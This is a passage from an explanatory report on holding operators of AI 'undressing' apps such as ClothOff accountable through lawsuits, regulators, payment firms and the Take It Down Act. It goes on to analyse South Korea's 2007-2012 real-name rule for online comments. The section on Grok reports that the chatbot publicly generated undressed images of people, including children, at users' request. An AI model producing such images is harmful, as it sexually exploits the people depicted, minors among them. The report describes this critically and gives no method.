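The New Jersey girl first sued the people who had used the app, but she could not get a full account of what they had made. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that she initially just wanted to find out what had happened and which images they had used. Because the claims involved child pornography laws, he said, people invoked their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves, and it became extremely difficult to get information from anybody.

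In October 2025 she sued the operators as well. Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court* reports that the defendants are AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, and two siblings in Minsk whom The Guardian had linked to ClothOff. A plaintiff normally has to serve defendants, which means formally delivering the court papers to them, before a case can go ahead. Indicator expected the defendants' location to be the biggest obstacle because it makes them hard to serve and even harder to hold accountable. The court does not appear to have issued a judgment by late 2026.

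If the case proceeds, it could expose more of the industry. The complaint alleges that several other undressing services send their requests through ClothOff's software, and the court could order ClothOff to hand over records that would confirm this.

Many victims can't identify the service that made the images. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, told Mantzarlis that victims have almost no legal recourse, partly because it is "almost impossible to determine what website generated the images". Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* describes a suit over hundreds of images of at least 59 girls. Families sued the school and several AI companies they could not name. The services have no reason to add a watermark that identifies them. ClothOff put the word "Fake" on its pictures, but the word doesn't identify the site, and it was so faint that Italy's data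 protection authority called it inadequate.

### Italy's order against ClothOff

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, needed only the company's name and website to act against ClothOff. It sent a formal request for information on 6 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, and issued an urgent order on 1 October. The order immediately restricted the company's processing of Italian users' data (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*). The Garante found that ClothOff had failed to keep minors from using the service or to stop users from uploading photos of children. ClothOff had told Fox News that making nude images of minors with its service was "technically impossible".

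Eight weeks is quick for a regulator facing an offshore company, but the order did not stop ClothOff from growing elsewhere. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports 1.98 million visits to ClothOff's main domain that same October, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. The figure is worldwide, so Italian visits may have fallen.

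In January 2026 the Garante issued another warning, this time to people who use ClothOff, Grok or ChatGPT to make deepfakes. By late 2026, more than two and a half years after The Guardian published its names, no regulator or court appears to have collected a penalty from ClothOff's operators. Heute's *Trotz Verbot* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine in ten undressing sites were still online despite an EU ban.

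### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024 Chiu sued the operators of 16 undressing sites, including ClothOff. The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024) reported that Chiu's office did not yet know who owned many of them. The city sued unnamed defendants and tried to identify them later, as Microsoft did in its case against Storm-2139.

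In June 2025, Briver, a site owner, agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running deepfake pornography sites, according to MLex's *Websites that make deepfake porn shut down, San Francisco city attorney announces* (2025). Around that time, the San Francisco City Attorney counted ten sites that were offline or no longer available in California, in *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*.

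By February 2026, when Indicator put the number of services in the case at 22, the position was this:

| San Francisco's lawsuit, February 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Defendants served | 8 |
| Defendants that had settled | 2 |
| Default judgments the city expected | At least 3 |
| Original sites shut down, at least in California | 11 |

Eleven of the original 16 sites is a good result for a city with no power over foreign companies. But "at least in California" is a large qualification, because a site that turns Californians away can still make a fake nude of a Californian for a customer in Nevada. Nobody appears to have published how many of the 11 came back under another name.

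The default judgments may be more useful than they look, because San Francisco might be able to seek court orders locking the addresses of undressing sites whose operators never appear. In June 2026 a Texas court ordered Verisign, the US company that runs the .com registry, to lock the address of a pornography site, motherless.com. The site's owner, a Luxembourg company, had ignored a lawsuit over age checks and the penalties that followed. According to Domain Brief's *Ein Gericht in Texas hat eine .com-Domain weltweit abschalten lassen*, the company can't have the address back until it deposits $9.14 million as security, introduces age checks and promises to pay the penalties.

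The Dutch domain registry, SIDN, objected that the court never had to decide whether it had jurisdiction, because the owner did not appear to contest it. The objection is serious because other governments could use the same method against websites that are lawful where their owners live. The method also doesn't reach addresses run by registries outside the United States. But it gives a default judgment some force against a defendant who will never pay voluntarily.

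The US Justice Department has also seized several domains used to publish deepfake nudes of famous women, TechSpot reported in June (*Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026).

### Hosts, sign-in services and payment firms

Undressing sites depend heavily on well-known companies. Lakatos and Mantzarlis's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined 85 of them in July 2025. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62, and customers could sign in to 53 with a Google account. Some took card payments through companies such as Coinbase and PayPal, either directly or through an intermediary.

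Any of these companies could act as a gatekeeper. Google's sign-in records might also show which of its account holders had logged in. That would give investigators a list of possible users, but it wouldn't show who made a particular picture.

Payment companies have acted quickly when someone pointed out a problem. After Bellingcat's investigation, G2A suspended the sellers who were collecting money for ClothOff and referred their accounts to legal authorities. Bellingcat's *AnyDream* (2023) describes an earlier case, in which Bellingcat asked the payment company Stripe about a site whose users had made fake pornography of a schoolteacher and a 17-year-old actress. The site's Stripe account disappeared shortly afterwards. Both companies acted only after a journalist prompted them, and ClothOff evidently found other ways to take payment.

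Advertising has been harder to police. In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline, a Hong Kong company that it said was behind the CrushAI undressing apps. The apps' promoters had used fake Facebook profiles to buy thousands of advertisements. Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) then linked two more Hong Kong companies to the apps. Indicator later reported that Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 undressing tools since 10 September.

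Even a complete advertising ban might not hurt the biggest services much. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* found that these services often get customers through referrals from pornography sites and creators, and seem to have many repeat customers.

App stores could make an app unavailable to all new customers at once, and they know which developer account submitted it. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that Chiu sent the two companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in July 2026. Eight were in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Removing them would not affect ClothOff's website.

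A September 2026 study by Hany Farid, Sophie Nightingale and Sarah Morgan examined 88 sites that published deepfake sexual images rather than making them to order. Cole (2026), in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, reports that the five dominant providers were Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton. All of them forbid illegal use of their services.

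The replies Cole received show why such rules often go unenforced. Google said it could not investigate without the names of the sites. WordPress said it was open-source software, not a host, and had no control over independently hosted sites. That is a fair answer for software anyone can download, but Farid pointed out that a related company runs WordPress.com, which hosts websites and could remove them.

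Nobody appears to have published traffic figures for an undressing site before and after a particular company dropped it, so it is hard to say how much losing a service provider reduces a site's use. The closest comparison available is a rough one. The 16 sites in San Francisco's lawsuit averaged about 2.1 million visits each per month in early 2024. In October 2025, ten leading sites received a little over 10 million visits in total, or about 1 million each. The largest sites may have lost traffic after the lawsuit, but the two samples differ, and some users may have moved to apps or smaller sites. Traffic to the ten sites was 4% higher than six months earlier, so any decline had stopped.

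That 4% rise isn't good evidence that gatekeeper action fails, because most gatekeepers had not acted. Half of those ten sites were still using Cloudflare, and six still offered Google sign-in.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives US victims a remedy that doesn't depend on finding the person who made an image or the service used to make it. Within 48 hours of a valid request, online platforms that host users' content must remove an intimate image published without consent. The duty covers deepfakes and copies of the image, as Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) explains. The Act also makes publishing such images a crime, but prosecutors must still find a defendant.

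The removal duty took effect in May 2026. That month the FTC, which enforces it, sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. Victims can report a platform that misses the deadline by following the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September. No lawsuit or fine under the duty appears to have followed by late 2026. It is too early to call this a failure, but the FCC's experience with robocallers suggests that warnings alone won't worry website operators who expect no further action.

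Under the Act, the New Jersey girl could have had pictures removed from a social media platform within two days, long before any court decided who was responsible. The Act could not have stopped her classmates from making more. A victim also has to find each image and ask every platform that has it to remove it. ClothOff probably falls outside the removal duty, because it delivers pictures to a customer instead of hosting posts.

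The short deadline may also lead cautious platforms to remove lawful pictures. Enforcement still depends on being able to identify the platform. Instagram will answer a letter from the FTC, but an anonymous forum abroad may not, and the agency would again have to look for the forum's owner or host.

### Grok, where everyone knew the company

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people, including children, in photographs, and it did so publicly. It was always clear that Grok had made the images and that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) had developed Grok.

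| | ClothOff | Grok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | An offshore company with hidden owners | A well-known US company |
| First wave of reported abuse | 2023 | Around New Year 2026 |
| First step by the Garante | Inquiry in August 2025 | Public warning on 8 January 2026 |
| Early result | Restrictions for Italian users | Image function limited to paying customers |
| Action against users | Victims had to find them | Arrests, some based on X's own reports |

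The Garante opened its inquiry into ClothOff nearly two years after the Spanish case, but it responded to Grok in about a week or two. CoinGeek's *Italy warns on AI deepfakes, UK critiques Grok for explicit images* describes the early reaction, including X's decision to restrict the image function. Knowing which company was responsible surely helped, but it can't explain the whole difference. Grok's images appeared in public on a huge platform, Musk joined in the trend, and by 2026 regulators had spent years hearing about undressing apps.

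The Garante's first formal measures also don't show known companies facing tougher action. It gave ClothOff a binding order, while its January warning was addressed to users. Garante (2026) also reminded providers of their duty to design their services properly, but did not impose a ban.

Limiting the image function to people who pay makes users easier to trace, since a paying customer usually leaves a card or an account in their own name, though it does not in itself make the images less harmful. Techdirt reports that police have arrested a number of people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. X had reported some of them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives such reports in the United States. ClothOff could presumably report its customers too, but it is unlikely to do so because its operators are hiding from the police.

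Victims also have a company to sue. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports that new plaintiffs joined a case in July against SpaceXAI and Stability AI, an image-model developer. They say people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children. The plaintiffs may lose, but they don't have to search for anonymous operators in Minsk.

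### Where a name was necessary

Several of the measures against anonymous services worked without identifying who was responsible, so attribution is not a precondition for reducing harm. The Garante restricted ClothOff without knowing who owned it, G2A cut off its sellers, and a platform can delete a picture under the Take It Down Act without knowing who made it.

Authorities need to know who an operator is to prevent repeat offences as well as to punish past ones. Briver's settlement bans it from running undressing sites in future, but the city can enforce that ban only against an owner it can recognise. When a court locks a domain or a host closes an account, an unidentified owner can start again elsewhere. Losing one domain would do little harm to ClothOff's operators, who have ten other services.

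A known operator can also change the product for all users, which a host or payment company cannot do. X, for example, restricted Grok's image function. To get a similar change from ClothOff, a regulator would have to reach operators who have a strong incentive to refuse, or make the app's suppliers deny it service so consistently that the business becomes unprofitable.

Identifying an operator does not guarantee its cooperation. When Minnesota banned undressing technology, xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) considers the ban very badly drafted and the challenge a good one. The anonymous services were never likely to obey the ban, but if xAI wins, it could stop applying to them too.

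## South Korea's real-name rule for online comments

From July 2007 to August 2012, anyone who wanted to comment on a large South Korean website had to prove their identity first. The rule put names on file before anybody had done anything wrong, whereas investigators who pursue an undressing site start with a website and have to look for a name.

Legislators acted after several incidents around 2005 in which anonymous users exposed and attacked private individuals. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) describes one in which a woman on the subway refused to clean up after her dog, a passenger posted photographs of her, and within days strangers had published her identity and her past. Online libel already carried up to three years in prison or a fine of 20 million won (about $20,000). The new rule was meant to make that threat credible by making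 offenders more likely to be found.

### How the rule worked

The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2012), the decision that ended the rule, describes how websites applied it:

1. The user gave a name and some proof of identity, typically a resident registration number, which is South Korea's national identification number.
2. A credit-rating agency usually checked the details for the website.
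3. The user posted the comment. Most sites showed only a nickname.
4. The site kept the identity record for as long as the comment stayed online and for six months afterwards.

Other readers therefore saw a pseudonym, but the website could connect it to a person. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), could order a site to comply and fine it up to 30 million won if it refused.

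At first the rule covered portals and user-content sites with at least 300,000 visitors a day, and news sites with at least 200,000. 설비건설, a Korean construction publication, reported that it initially applied to 35 companies and 1,150 public bodies. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily visitors for every type of site, and the number of private websites covered rose from 37 to 153. The KCC exempted blogs, members-only sites and social networks, which it regarded as private.

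According to Cho and Kim, most large websites checked identities at sign-up before the rule began, and existing members did not have to do anything new. The rule changed these members' understanding of the risk of being traced more than it changed the information websites held about them.

### Whether comments became less abusive

Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) reports the KCC's own figures. Three academic studies tested the rule. Cho and Kim counted swear words on two political forums. Woo, Nah and Choi studied a community portal in *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구* (2010). Cho and Kwon compared 26 news sites in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (2015).

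| Study | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KCC | Malicious comments, 2007 and 2008 | Down from 13.9% to 13.0% |
| Cho and Kim, nickname forum | Posts with swear words, 60 days before and after | Down from 5.16% to 3.71% |
| Cho and Kim, real-name forum | The same | 4.66% before, 4.71% after |
| Woo, Nah and Choi | Posts and replies before and after | Less abuse in replies, no less in posts |
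| Cho and Kwon | Sites with and without compulsory checks, April 2012 | No less abuse with checks, and even more |

The KCC reported a fall of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6% in relative terms. Poynter (2012) reported this as 0.9%. The figure may understate the rule's effect, because the rule was already in force for the last five months of 2007. The KCC also had no comparison group, so something else could have caused the change.

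Cho and Kim found the best evidence for the rule. Posts with swear words fell by 28% on the nickname forum, whereas their share had risen from 5.95% to 6.68% over the same period of 2006. The rule made little difference on the other forum, which had always displayed real names. One would expect this pattern if people behaved better because they felt less anonymous.

But individual users did not clearly reform. Of 199 people who had sworn on the nickname forum in the month before the rule, 32% swore again in the following month, compared with 30% of a similar group a year earlier. Users were also less likely to return. Of those who had posted in the month before the rule, 31% posted again in the next month, compared with 37% in 2006. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a change in who was posting. That would still help people on that forum, but the overall benefit would be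 smaller if the abusive users had only gone elsewhere.

The length of the study also matters. According to Cho and Kim, Woo and colleagues looked at only ten days on either side of the rule's start date. Over six months, the share of posts with swear words on the nickname forum Cho and Kim studied fell further, to 3.26%. This suggests the effect did not wear off quickly. But the number of posts more than doubled over those months, which included a presidential election, so different people may have been posting.

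Cho and Kwon, whose result appears to be the opposite of Cho and Kim's, studied the rule in its last months. The KCC had announced in December 2011 that it would abandon the rule, and some news sites stopped checking identities before the April 2012 election. Cho and Kwon treated the difference between sites as random, but it may not have been, because a site with unusually abusive commenters had more reason to keep the checks. The study is better evidence that the checks had no large benefit than that they made people ruder.

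They also found less abuse from people who chose to log in through a social network, where their friends could see what they wrote. Polite people may be more willing to log in this way, but commenters may also care more about their friends' opinion than about a small risk of prosecution.

All these studies measured abusive language, which is a poor substitute for unlawful comments because swearing is often lawful and a defamatory lie can be polite. A direct test of the rule would compare how many offenders investigators identified with and without the websites' records, but none of these studies reports those figures.

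### Lost comments, foreign sites and stored identities

Woo and colleagues found that after the rule began, people posted less, deleted more of their posts, and used fewer internet addresses. In Son and Jeong (2019), *인터넷 실명제* ("Internet real-name system"), a debate between a lawyer and a law professor, Son cites this research as showing that the number of participants fell to about a third of its earlier level. Cho and Kim found no lasting fall in participation. Some self-censorship may not show in their six-month figures, though, because a political controversy can bring in many new commenters while others stay silent.

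Some foreigners and overseas Koreans could not comment at all because they lacked a resident registration number, which the most common identity check required.

Users could avoid the rule by using foreign websites. In 2009 YouTube refused to verify users and turned off uploads and comments on its South Korean site, but Global Voices reports that users could easily get around this restriction. The rule thus put domestic websites at a disadvantage without identifying users who switched to foreign ones. By 2012, users were also moving to social networks, which the rule had never covered.

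Storing identities created another risk. Poynter reports that hackers inundated Korean sites, presumably in search of valuable identities. Many sites had collected registration numbers before 2007, so the rule was not the only cause, but it made record-keeping compulsory. A site that never deleted a comment had to keep the commenter's details indefinitely.

### The case for anonymous speech

The KCC argued that the rule left anonymous speech intact because nobody had to display a real name. The Constitutional Court disagreed, defining the freedom of anonymous speech as being able to speak without disclosing one's identity to anyone, including the website. A nickname hides an employee's identity from a colleague who reads the comments, but not from an official who can demand the website's records.

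The Court valued anonymity because it lets people criticise the state and majority opinion despite pressure to keep quiet, and gives those without power or status more influence. Son adds whistleblowers and sexual minorities to those who benefit, and cites two US Supreme Court decisions, a 1960 ruling against forcing people who hand out leaflets to identify themselves and a 1995 ruling that struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous election leaflets. *Unconstitutionality of Internet Real Name System* objects more generally that nobody should acquire a legal duty merely by exercising a constitutional right.

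Jeong replies that people who have nothing unlawful to say can sign their names, and that people who do should accept the consequences. This is a good answer to someone who wants to commit libel without being sued, but a weak one to someone who could lose their job over a lawful comment. Kwon (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 사내게시판 '나우톡' 실명제로 전환* that Samsung Electronics began showing authors' names on its staff forum in August 2026, partly because of anonymous attacks on individuals. The change may protect employees from bullying, but it will also make it harder for them to criticise a manager.

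### Why the Court struck the rule down

Three people and Media Today, an online news company, challenged the rule. The three had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube and two Korean news sites. On 23 August 2012 the Court unanimously ruled in the challengers' favour.

The Court accepted that the government could try to reduce abuse, and that identity checks were a suitable way to do it. It also rejected the claim that the rule was censorship, since no official reviewed the comments. The rule failed because the state had less restrictive ways to reach the same goal:

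- Investigators could trace an offender afterwards through an internet address or other evidence.
- Websites could remove or temporarily block a harmful comment, and the authorities could order them to act.
- Courts could award damages or punish the author.

Tracing fails if the offender uses someone else's computer or account. The Court acknowledged this but pointed out that an identity check also fails if the offender uses someone else's name and number. The two methods may still fail at different rates, because an internet address may lead to a connection that a whole household shares, while a website's record names one person. The Court gave no figures for either method, so its claim that enforcing existing laws would deter people more effectively was largely a judgment.

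The Court's objections to the rule's breadth were stronger. The KCC chose which sites to cover using three research agencies' estimates of visitor numbers, although nobody had a clear method for counting repeat visitors or users abroad. The rule applied all year to every comment on most major sites, and in the Court's words treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". A restriction on so many lawful speakers needed a clearer benefit than the KCC could show, since its own research did not find that abuse had fallen significantly.

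### What defenders wanted to keep

Identity checks remained popular. Jeong cites an October 2019 poll in which 69.5% supported real names for comments and 24.0% opposed them. The poll was taken after many people had blamed abusive comments for an entertainer's death. *Controversy brews over online quasi-real name system* (Shin, 2021) reports that a November 2020 survey found 80% in favour.

Jeong mainly argues that preventing abuse is kinder than punishing it. A person who has to sign a comment may decide not to post abuse, so there is no victim and no prosecution. Jeong would not necessarily bring back registration numbers. Websites could encourage people to use their names, as Facebook does, and offer a separate board for those who want to stay anonymous. This would avoid many of the rule's drawbacks, but the worst offenders would probably choose the anonymous board.

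A narrower real-name duty still applies to message boards run by public institutions. The Constitutional Court upheld it five to four in December 2022, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. In decision 2019헌마654 (2022), the majority reasoned that these boards mostly deal with public matters and that abuse could disrupt an institution's work. People can also discuss the same matters anonymously elsewhere, which was much harder when the rule covered most major sites. In 2015 the Court upheld another narrow duty, which covered comments about candidates on news sites during election campaigns, but it struck that duty down in 2021.

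Websites can also make users more accountable without knowing their names. In March 2020 Naver, South Korea's largest portal, began showing each commenter's past comments. Bu reports in *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%* that by June Naver was deleting 63.3% fewer comments for breaking its rules than at the start of the year, while the total number of comments had fallen by only 0.7%. Naver also introduced new blocking and filtering tools in those months, so the histories account for only part of the drop in deletions. Lee and Bang (2021), in *댓글이력 공개가 포털 뉴스 댓글에 미치는 영향*, compared Naver with the rival portal Daum and found that the histories made comments longer and more positive but no better in quality.

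South Korea's newest measure targets people with large audiences. Jung (2026) reports in *Korea's 'fake news' law set to redraw online speech rules* that YouTubers with more than 100,000 subscribers and high-traffic TikTok accounts have faced punitive damages for unlawful content since 7 July 2026. Critics fear censorship, but the higher damages don't require every commenter to register, and the owner of a successful channel can't abandon it as easily as a commenter can abandon a nickname.

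### Identifying everyone or tracing a suspect

Identifying everyone in advance helps only with offenders whom investigators could not have found anyway. Suppose 100 of a website's 100,000 commenters break the law, and investigators could trace 60 of them without identity records and 80 with them. The rule then lets investigators find 20 more offenders, but the website has to store the identities of 99,900 people who did nothing wrong. If 25 of the 100 offenders move to a foreign site where nobody can trace them, investigators find 80% of the remaining 75, which is 60, the same number as without the rule.

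These numbers are invented, but they show why the move to foreign sites weakened the rule so much. Offenders have more reason to leave than other users do, and the benefit is lost if even a minority of them go.

Tracing on request, as US phone companies do with suspicious calls, limits the search to people connected with a suspected offence. An independent body can also check the reason for each request before anyone learns a name. But tracing only works if the records already exist. If an internet company has deleted its logs, or the offender used a public connection, the investigation may go no further. The Court's less restrictive alternative therefore depended on other companies in the chain knowing who their customers were.

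South Korea still has much of that infrastructure. Son notes that the major portals voluntarily kept indirect identity checks at sign-up, but that abuse continued. Park (2026), in *대포폰·명의도용 뿌리뽑는다*, reports that the government is also phasing in face checks for phone contracts from July 2026 to stop criminals from registering phones in other people's names. China requires real-name registration more widely, and South Korea's experience suggests that such a system will also have to deal with stolen identities.

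A verified account doesn't guarantee a genuine comment, either. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, a legislator asked Naver whether it should abolish comments, citing the danger of manipulation and a study of about 110 million comments. Jeong Yu-rim reports in *최민희 "댓글 없애면 안 되나"* (2026) that Naver had found abnormal traffic around reviews of several films and asked the police to investigate.
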